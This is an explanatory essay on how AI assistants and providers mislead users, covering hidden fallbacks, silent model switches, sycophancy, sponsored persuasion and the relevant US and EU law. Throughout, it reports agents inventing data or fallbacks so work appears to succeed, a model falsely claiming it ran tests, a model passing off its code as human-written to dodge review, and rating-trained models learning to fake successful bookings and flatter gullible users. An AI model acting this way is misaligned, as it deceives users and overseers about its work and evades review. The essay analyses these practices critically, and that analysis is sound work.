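Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, can hide a fallback in what they build. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a page that shows last month's sales, and the agent can't log in to the payment system. It could stop and report the problem, or it could fill the page with invented orders so that the charts appear. Programmers routinely use placeholder data during development, which is harmless if the page is marked "sample data". Without that label, the owner might order stock based on sales that never happened.

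A variant of this is harder to catch. The agent connects the page properly but adds a rule that if the payment system doesn't respond, the page should show yesterday's total, zero, or some typical figure. The page works when the owner checks it. Months later the connection breaks, and the page keeps showing believable numbers with no error message. Netflix's popular films are also a substitute, but here somebody relies on the substitute as fact.

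Whether this is deception in the sense used here depends on why the agent does it. The agent may be copying a habit from the code it learned from. But if its training rewards software that runs and passes automated tests, an invented number can earn a reward that an error message would not, and the agent is then rewarded for giving the owner a false belief.

Related documented cases include agents reporting work they never did. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes one case in which the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not, and another in which it concluded that it had found a security flaw from a test it never ran. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. In the thread on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user describes a leftover record in a test database that kept clashing with new test users. Instead of leading the user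 to the record, the agent added code that made up unusual names and email addresses to avoid the clash. This workaround was at least visible in the code changes, where the user found it, but someone who can't read code could not have found it that way.

The hidden fallback can also be a person. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "machine", concealed a human player, and some modern services have sold human work as automation. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that the app's AI completed almost no purchases on its own and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

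A person may do the job better than a model would, so secretly handing it to staff often doesn't lower quality. But the user's false belief matters for privacy, because they might type into software a medical question or home address that they would not give to a stranger in a call centre. Handing difficult cases to staff is a sensible design if the interface displays "a person will read this" before the user writes. The deception can also go the other way, as in a case on Anthropic's list where Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

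### A policy page or a notice on the screen

Anthropic used two kinds of disclosure for Fable 5. For three kinds of request, it promised to notify users when and where the switch happened. For the fourth, it relied on a passage in the system card, which most of the people affected would never have opened. Willison drew attention to that passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. The launch post probably made matters worse, because it listed three areas and promised to inform users, so readers would reasonably assume that the list was complete.

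Even a user who reads the policy learns only that some answers may be weakened. This can create the 40% suspicion in the example above, but the user still can't tell whether a particular answer was weakened. The notice Anthropic later described, as quoted by Constellation Research, states that the model has switched and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The user can then rephrase the request, take it elsewhere or report a mistake.

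Unlike notices, though, policy documents show researchers and journalists the whole practice, including its reasons and estimated scale, and let people object before they run into it. Without the system card, critics would not have found the silent safeguard in June 2026, and it might have stayed in place for months. OpenAI's September 2025 blog post also gave early warning, though it became less accurate when the router began to cover more than acute distress.

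People stop reading notices that appear too often. Netflix had little reason to interrupt viewers to tell them its recommendation system was broken. An assistant should announce a switch prominently when knowing about it would change what the user does next, such as when they are relying on the answer to write security software or return a laptop. For smaller changes, a model name or an "offline" label beside the reply may be enough.

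A notice also has to reach the person who needs it. When a developer opts in to automatic switching through Anthropic's API, the response data records which model answered, but the developer decides what the app shows. If it shows only the text, its users get no sign of the switch, unlike the telephone callers, who at least heard a stranger answer.

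## Who gains when users are misled

Some misleading behaviour results from a developer's choice, such as not showing users a model switch. Other misleading behaviour develops without anyone choosing it, because providers train assistants on users' ratings and keep the versions that people return to.

### How ratings can teach a model to lie

A rating can reflect only what the user knows when giving it. If an assistant claims to have booked a flight and hasn't, the user may give a thumbs-up and not find out until they reach the airport. By then, the rating may already be in the training data.

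Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this situation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the latest version of the model towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones. In one setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and users tended to mark down replies that mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the model was learning to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?") or to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

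In another setting, simulated users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them were gullible and would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged these users and gave everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and the trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

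Williams and colleagues designed some of the users to reward bad behaviour, and real people are rarely labelled as gullible. The experiment therefore shows that ratings are enough to produce such behaviour, but it can't show how often commercial training does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

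The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive signals from users and launched the update.

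OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user metrics.

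Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

No one seems to have wanted the flattery, but it still fits the working definition of deception wherever users gave a thumbs-up because they believed undeserved praise. The release is harder to call an accident, because OpenAI's staff had warned against it.

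Users in the A/B tests may have liked what the public hated because each of them saw only their own conversations. Someone who is told that their idea is brilliant may believe it. When thousands of people post ChatGPT's compliments online, they can see that it calls nearly everyone's idea brilliant.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. But the version it restored was also sycophantic, as Sam Altman acknowledged when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

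### Satisfied now, worse off later

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help when users eventually discover the harm, but some users never discover it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or sent a message it had drafted, often because these users already regretted it. One wrote, "I should have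 listened to my own intuition".

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. The results still suggest that ratings reflect harm mainly when users notice it before rating. But such feedback doesn't necessarily make a model worse. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the average reply. That reward model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

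In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how often it answered correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first scored 82%, the ordinary version 60% and the most flattering version 9%. Yet 200 people who discussed policy questions with the different versions rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using the versions' feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

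Users may have rated the accurate version lower because of its tone, since the instructions changed both its tone and its willingness to disagree. Users also rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, so a provider whose model is already agreeable may have little to gain from making it more so.

Return visits have the same weakness as ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went into hospital. These cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. But if someone returns for hours every day because a chatbot confirms their delusion, a measure of daily use counts that as a success.

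### Gains and losses by behaviour

| Behaviour | Users | Provider | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Get a quick, clear answer, but may skip a check they needed | Gets better ratings, but risks blame for errors | A patient may get the wrong drug if the doctor relied on an overbroad summary |
| Displays of work | Know the assistant is running, but may wait longer or trust a check that never happened | Gets credit for effort, even for a saved answer | Competitors that answer instantly may look careless |
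| Friendly framing | Get comfort and tact, but may get a less accurate answer | Gets return visits, but risks lawsuits over vulnerable users | The other person in a quarrel may not get an apology |
| Hidden fallbacks | Get an answer instead of an error, but may act on a weaker one | Saves money or limits misuse, but risks suspicion of every poor answer | The public may be safer if the switch stops an attack, but a user's customers may suffer from a bad answer |

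Misled users see most of their gains during the conversation, when they might rate it, and most of their losses later. Third parties can't rate the reply, so training on user ratings doesn't account for how it affects them.

### When the deceived person may benefit

Some experiments suggest that people can do better when they don't know they are dealing with a machine. The best known, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* adds that they were customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%, as customers became curt and thought the bot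 less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

This is good evidence that concealment helped the seller. Whether it helped the customers depends on whether they needed the product, which a count of purchases can't show. Customers' attitudes to bots may also have changed since 2019. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial of AI sales agents, but every agent identified itself as AI in its greeting, so the trial can't show whether disclosure still reduces purchases as much.

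*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to showing a benefit for the people deceived. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Participants played against a person or a bot, and the researchers told half of them truthfully which it was. Bots that passed as human got the most cooperation. Telling people they were playing a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which erased the bots' advantage. People who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the deception probably raised some participants' own earnings. The researchers advised another group to treat the bot like a human because people do better that way, but this made no difference.

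These bots could not talk. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a similar game, most of them against GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate, and in 84% when they could chat before each series of rounds. With a chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as others did with a human. Anwar and Georgalos did not disguise the AI as a person, so they can't rule out that a disguise would have raised cooperation further. They also cite several 2025 papers in which people still cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. But chatting with an openly identified AI raised cooperation far more in their game than hiding the bot's identity had in 2019.

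Emotional support follows a similar pattern. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than messages from people did, but that recipients felt less heard once they realised a message came from AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes a later replication in which researchers randomly labelled AI-written replies as human or AI, and readers found those labelled human more empathetic. The loss from disclosure may be modest, though. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) describes one such study in which people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labelled, so disclosure removed the AI's advantage but did not make it worse than a person.

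The clearest recent case for concealment comes from health. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it with a chatbot. Some knew it was AI, while others thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who knew it was AI, and by about 13 among those who thought it was human. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to find a machine less threatening, but participants found the supposed human more neutral, which seemed to explain much of the difference.

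If losing a false belief about a disease is good for people, this deception did them some good. The size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and these may have been the most suspicious participants. An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues, on conspiracy theories in general, found no meaningful difference between the labels. A human disguise would presumably also help a chatbot spread a conspiracy theory.

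Consent is also hard to get. As Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out, a bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy. The empathy research suggests that many would refuse, because people choose human empathy even though they rate AI empathy higher.

### Advertising and subscriptions

How a provider earns money affects which of users' false beliefs are profitable. A provider that sells subscriptions benefits from keeping users happy enough to renew, which can favour flattery. If the fee is flat, each answer costs the provider money, so it also has a reason to switch to a cheaper model. A provider that sells advertising benefits from longer conversations and, if sponsors pay for sales, from steering users towards their products.

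*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, April 2026) reported that major companies were already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, though they had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". To measure the effect of such content, the researchers had 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book from a real catalogue using either a search page or an assistant running on one of five leading models. They chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better than the rest on average.

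| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| High in search results | 22% | 3% |
| First in the assistant's list, with neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

(The last column is the average share of the books a participant named that were really sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.)

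Position alone had little effect, but compared with search, persuasion by the assistant nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The unsponsored four-fifths of the catalogue received 39% of the choices, a loss for those books' authors. Only 22% of participants noticed any bias when the assistant was persuading them, and 15% when it also hid its intent. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by about 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

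The readers' losses are less clear. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book whether or not the assistant had persuaded them. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. The sponsorship was therefore not material to that choice for most people, though this test would hardly detect a difference of a few cents in value. The potential harm would be much greater with a mortgage or a medicine. People who used the assistant were more satisfied than those who searched, but no more confident that the book suited them, so satisfaction scores would have made the sponsored assistant look like an improvement.

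Other disclosures may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment from July in which people talked with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants were told that it would try to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues' warning also revealed that the assistant would promote some products, so the results may differ because of the topic. People may guard their opinions on public issues more carefully than their choice of a free book.

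### When competition and reputation punish deception

Market competition may partly solve the problem, since users who discover that they have been misled can leave. Public anger made OpenAI withdraw its April update within days, and Anthropic dropped Fable 5's silent safeguard even faster.

But misleading a user still pays if

$$g > d \times L$$

where g is the provider's gain, d is the chance that the user finds out and blames the provider, and L is what the provider then loses. Suppose a hidden switch to a cheaper model saves $2 per user each month, and a user who discovers it cancels a subscription worth $100 in future profit. The switch pays as long as fewer than 2% of users discover it each month. Competition therefore protects users best when they can see the deception, know who is responsible and have somewhere better to go.

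Feedback helps with the first condition. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people talked with an assistant and learned whether answers were right, an assistant with a helpful record was more persuasive than one with an unhelpful record. Reputation should work this way, but in the final trials the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, and people still agreed with the one that had a helpful record 67% of the time. A provider with a good reputation may therefore mislead people more easily, at least until they find out.

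During the sales trial in *Selling in the Wild*, the researchers paused an agent if complaints exceeded three times the site's earlier rate. They also had human auditors read a random sample of conversations.

Competition can even favour a misleading product when users like it. Fortune (2026) reported that users fought OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o that February, partly because they found its replacement cold. Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o daily, though that could be 100,000 people. In October 2025, Nick Turley had told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

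## What the law and company rules forbid

Users can't leave a provider over a deception they never discover, so competition alone protects them poorly, but a regulator can demand the provider's records. The main such regulator in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce.

### The FTC's three-part test

Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

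The FTC doesn't have to show that a company intended to deceive or that anyone was actually misled, so it doesn't need to settle whose intention counts when a model misleads someone. A provider whose training accidentally removed caveats can't defend itself by saying that nobody wanted overconfident users. Intent can still help the FTC's case. If a company meant to convey a certain impression, the agency presumes that consumers who got that impression were reasonable, and it infers that the claim was material.

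The statement has no exception for benevolent deception either. It requires "detriment", but it treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept", so consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently had they known the truth, even if someone else thinks they chose well.

The "reasonable consumer" standard protects companies from complaints based on far-fetched readings. The FTC's example is a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of consumers share it, and misleading that minority is enough to count as deception. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. It would therefore judge a companion app aimed at lonely teenagers by what lonely teenagers are likely to believe.

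Under the FTC's test, omitting a useful fact is deceptive only when it leaves consumers with a false expectation.

### A paid model, silently replaced

Suppose a $20 monthly plan promises the provider's strongest model, but at busy times a smaller model answers without any notice on the screen. The analysis of this hypothetical case that follows is not a ruling.

If the screen still shows the stronger model's name, the provider is making a false statement, and the first element is easy to establish. If the screen shows only the product's name, the case depends on what subscribers expect. In one case the FTC cites, it found that a car dealer, Peacock Buick, could mislead buyers by selling late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how they had been used, because buyers would assume the cars had not been used in damaging ways. In another, it dismissed a complaint about unmarked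 crafts sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers thought Alaska natives had made them. A subscriber paying full price for the "strongest model" looks more like the car buyer. If the promise is vaguer, such as "advanced AI", the FTC might need a survey to show what subscribers expect.

On the second element, the provider would probably point to a help page that mentions the switch. The FTC says that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression, since reasonable people often don't read it, though it can be enough for a qualification of little relevance. A usage limit printed next to the price would be a much stronger defence. The FTC also considers the audience, and would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Anthropic could therefore have argued that the researchers affected by Fable 5's silent safeguard were likely to read system cards.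 That argument is weak, because even a researcher who had read all 319 pages of the card could not tell which answers were affected.

Materiality should be the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes that information about a product's central characteristics is too. If the plan with the stronger model costs more, the price difference is evidence that customers care which model they get.

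The FTC also doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are justified, so even a switch to a better model can be material. Someone who pays for GPT-4o because they like its manner loses what they chose when a reasoning model replaces it, even if the new model gives safer advice.

A plan that displays the wrong model's name would probably count as deceptive under the FTC's test, but one that clearly states its limits at the point of sale probably would not. Having a safety reason for switching models would not change this, because the deception test, unlike the FTC's separate test for unfairness, does not weigh benefits against harm. The FTC can still choose not to bring a case.

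### A "thinking" label on a timer

Suppose that an assistant fetches a stored answer and shows "Thinking…" for four seconds before displaying it.

A "Thinking…" label can be misleading without containing a false sentence. The FTC looks at the "net impression", including pictures and layout, and has applied the same test to advertisements whose format disguises what they are (FTC, 2016). Showing "Thinking…" for four seconds suggests that the assistant is working on this user's question.

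It is less clear whether a reasonable user would believe this. "Thinking" might be a conventional name that nobody takes literally, like "Danish" for a pastry. But in Tan and colleagues' study, nearly a third of the people who noticed a delay took it as a sign of thinking or processing. That would be a significant minority, though the study tested pauses rather than labels.

The case would probably fail on materiality. Few people would do anything differently if they learned that the four seconds were an animation, and the FTC would need evidence that they would. The case would be much stronger if the provider sold a more expensive plan by promising longer thinking, because the label would then describe what customers were paying for. It would also be much stronger if the label read "Checking the shop's terms", because the laptop buyer might then skip their own check. Skipping that check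 counts even though the buyer purchases nothing from the assistant at that moment, because material information can affect conduct other than a purchase. For example, the FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which owners would need only after buying the car.

### Five European rules

The European Union has no single test like the FTC's. Several laws overlap, and the newest ones are often narrower than their summaries suggest.

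| Rule | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Bans misleading consumers into decisions about a purchase or contract | Applies since December 2007 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Bans online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through interface design | Applies since February 17, 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that cause significant harm | Applies since February 2, 2025 |
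| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Would cover dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation | Planned, not law |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans dark patterns only on online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant normally isn't spread to anyone. If a companion app has a public gallery of user-made characters, the gallery might count as a platform. Article 25 also exempts small companies and excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law, including many of the tricks shops use on consumers.

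The AI Act's ban applies directly to assistants, but only if they use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise would not have. The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. According to the Act's preamble, the harm need not be intended, and ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

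The harm condition excludes most of the behaviour described so far. Salvi and colleagues' assistant nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but choosing the wrong e-book is not a significant harm. Neither is spending an extra minute and a half on a companion app because it promised "one more thing". A companion that talks a suicidal user out of seeking help or an assistant that steers people into ruinous loans could plausibly qualify.

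Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains several transparency duties, including rules on marking AI-generated content and disclosing deepfakes. The main one for assistants requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. ChatGPT's users already know this, so the duty would matter more for an AI sales agent that customers might take for a person. Nothing in Article 50 requires a provider to reveal which model answered, whether the answer came from storage or whether the "thinking" was real. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act would not change the start date for the duty to disclose AI interaction.

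The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the oldest law in the table, probably covers the silent downgrade best. It bans misleading statements and omissions that would lead an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or contract that they wouldn't otherwise make, which is close to the FTC's test. A subscriber who renews because they believe they are getting the stronger model has made such a decision. The directive would also cover the laptop buyer if the shop itself ran the assistant and it misstated the buyer's right to return the laptop.

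National authorities have used these consumer rules against overconfident answers. Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese provider DeepSeek in June 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its models could invent information. It closed the case in early 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings, though a general warning can't show users which answers to check.

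The Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of the gaps. In its programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Companies will not have to comply until the European Parliament and the member states pass the law, which usually takes years.

### California's companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and some video game characters. The law may well cover a general assistant with memory and a warm manner, although its provider would probably argue otherwise.

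If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is an AI. The operator must tell any user it knows is a minor that the chatbot is an AI, even if no reasonable person would mistake it for a human. By default, it must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

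Such reminders may make a companion less likable, so a company that adds them voluntarily may lose users to one that doesn't. Requiring them of every company removes much of that disadvantage. But the law is mostly about whether users think the software is human. It does little for an adult who knows the chatbot is software but still believes it would miss them, and the notice rule doesn't stop the chatbot from pleading when the user says goodbye.

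### Subpoenas and lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a probe that had begun that summer. An agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations, but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

Most of what is known about the contents of the FTC's demands comes from an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The demands followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi,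 2026) reports that on October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them.

Nothing made public shows that the FTC is looking at silent model switches, overconfident answers or friendly personas. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it may compare what the companies promised with what they did, as in an ordinary deception case. The FTC uses this kind of subpoena to gather evidence before possible litigation, and receiving one is not an accusation of wrongdoing. But Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

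The FTC has applied its test to exaggerated claims about an assistant. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled, and an order made final in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The case was about the company's advertising. Under the 1983 statement, an objective claim is deceptive if the company has no reasonable basis for it, so a provider that advertises its assistant as accurate needs evidence. A case over one confident wrong answer would be harder to bring.

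On the day the subpoenas went out, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on a broader theory. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Iowa's attorney general accused it of posing as users' "fake friend". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for younger users and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

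Part of the states' case is the conventional claim that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. Their claim about agreeableness goes further. If courts accept it, a chatbot's trained agreeableness could itself count as a deceptive practice, even if the company made no false statement in its advertising. The courts have not yet decided either claim.

### What companies tell their models

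Some companies publish rules that are stricter about honesty than the law. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose for the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft published a draft code for its MAI models in September 2026.

Under consumer law, a true but misleading statement is unlawful only if it is likely to affect a decision. Anthropic's rule has no such threshold. The constitution forbids Claude to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and it rules out white lies. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of how Anthropic tests for this, also lists misleading omissions. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec are closer to the legal test. They forbid the assistant to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding.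 Users can waive this protection, for example to play a game, but developers who build on the model can't waive it for them. Under either rule, an assistant that knew about the exception for business purchases should have mentioned it to a laptop buyer who seemed to be buying for a firm.

Both documents also include rules on expressing uncertainty honestly. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the constitution's requirement of "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". Anthropic also counts vague, hedge-heavy answers as a failure of honesty, so Claude can't satisfy the rule by adding caveats everywhere. The Model Spec ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to rate confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, so a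 company can publish the right rule and still train its model to break it.

A business can give Claude another name and personality, and Claude may decline to say which company's model it is. But it may not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The Model Spec also lets developers set a persona within its honesty rules. Under the spec, the assistant should treat its own consciousness as an open question, which would rule out a flat "I feel your pain" as well as a flat denial that it is conscious.

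Under the constitution, Claude may refuse a task without giving its reasons, but it must not deliberately weaken a result while pretending otherwise. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should be open about where it may have failed to complete a task. Microsoft's draft focuses on oversight. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the company's models must not obscure the record of their actions or hide information from human auditors, and must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Bishop (2026) adds in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that they may not hide their reasoning. These rules would help an auditor with access to the records more directly than a user who sees only the reply.

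### Rules for the model, choices by the company

Fable 5's silent safeguard was designed to weaken answers without telling users, which the constitution forbids Claude to do. But Anthropic planned to weaken them from outside, by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, so the model could have tried its best and told no lie. The constitution governs Claude's behavior, and its rule against watered-down work didn't stop the company from watering the work down itself. This is worse because Anthropic justifies its honesty rules by saying that people need to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world", in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

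The Model Spec has the same gap. It can prohibit a model from misstating which model it is, but a router selects the model that answers, and designers decide whether the screen shows its name. Separately from the Spec, OpenAI has made a product commitment that Codex will not silently switch models through one particular control.

According to Hennis, Microsoft's draft code explicitly applies to models rather than products, and doesn't extend to other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. One of Microsoft's models is built into GitHub Copilot, which also offers models from other suppliers. If Copilot rerouted a request from the Microsoft model to another supplier's, as it rerouted GPT-5.3 Codex traffic in July 2026, the code would stop applying partway through the user's work. When the draft appeared, Microsoft said it was not yet using it in training, so the draft had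 not shaped the models then available. The company planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development in 2027.

None of these documents gives users a way to enforce it. The FTC might be able to enforce them, because a public promise about how a product behaves is a representation to consumers. Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5 that users would be informed "whenever this occurs" for three kinds of flagged request. If Anthropic had broken that promise, the FTC could have treated it as an ordinary false claim. The FTC would find it much harder to do this with a description of the character a company hopes its model will have, and Microsoft describes its draft as a north star, not a guarantee of present-day performance.

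## Tests that separate helpful simplification from manipulation

To apply the FTC's deception test or Anthropic's constitution to an assistant, one must first work out whether it misleads people, which is rarely clear from its design. Narwane and colleagues point out that helpful and deceptive assistants can use the same techniques, which makes them hard to tell apart. For example, leaving out detail may spare the laptop buyer a page of legal text or hide the exception for business purchases. Philosophers have proposed several general criteria for manipulation and deception. Each gives the wrong result in some cases, but the failures show what a practical test should measure.

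### Hidden influence and its rivals

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulating people online can cost them money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. They define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they mean influence that people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". An assistant that pushes a sponsor's books while concealing its instructions fits this definition well.

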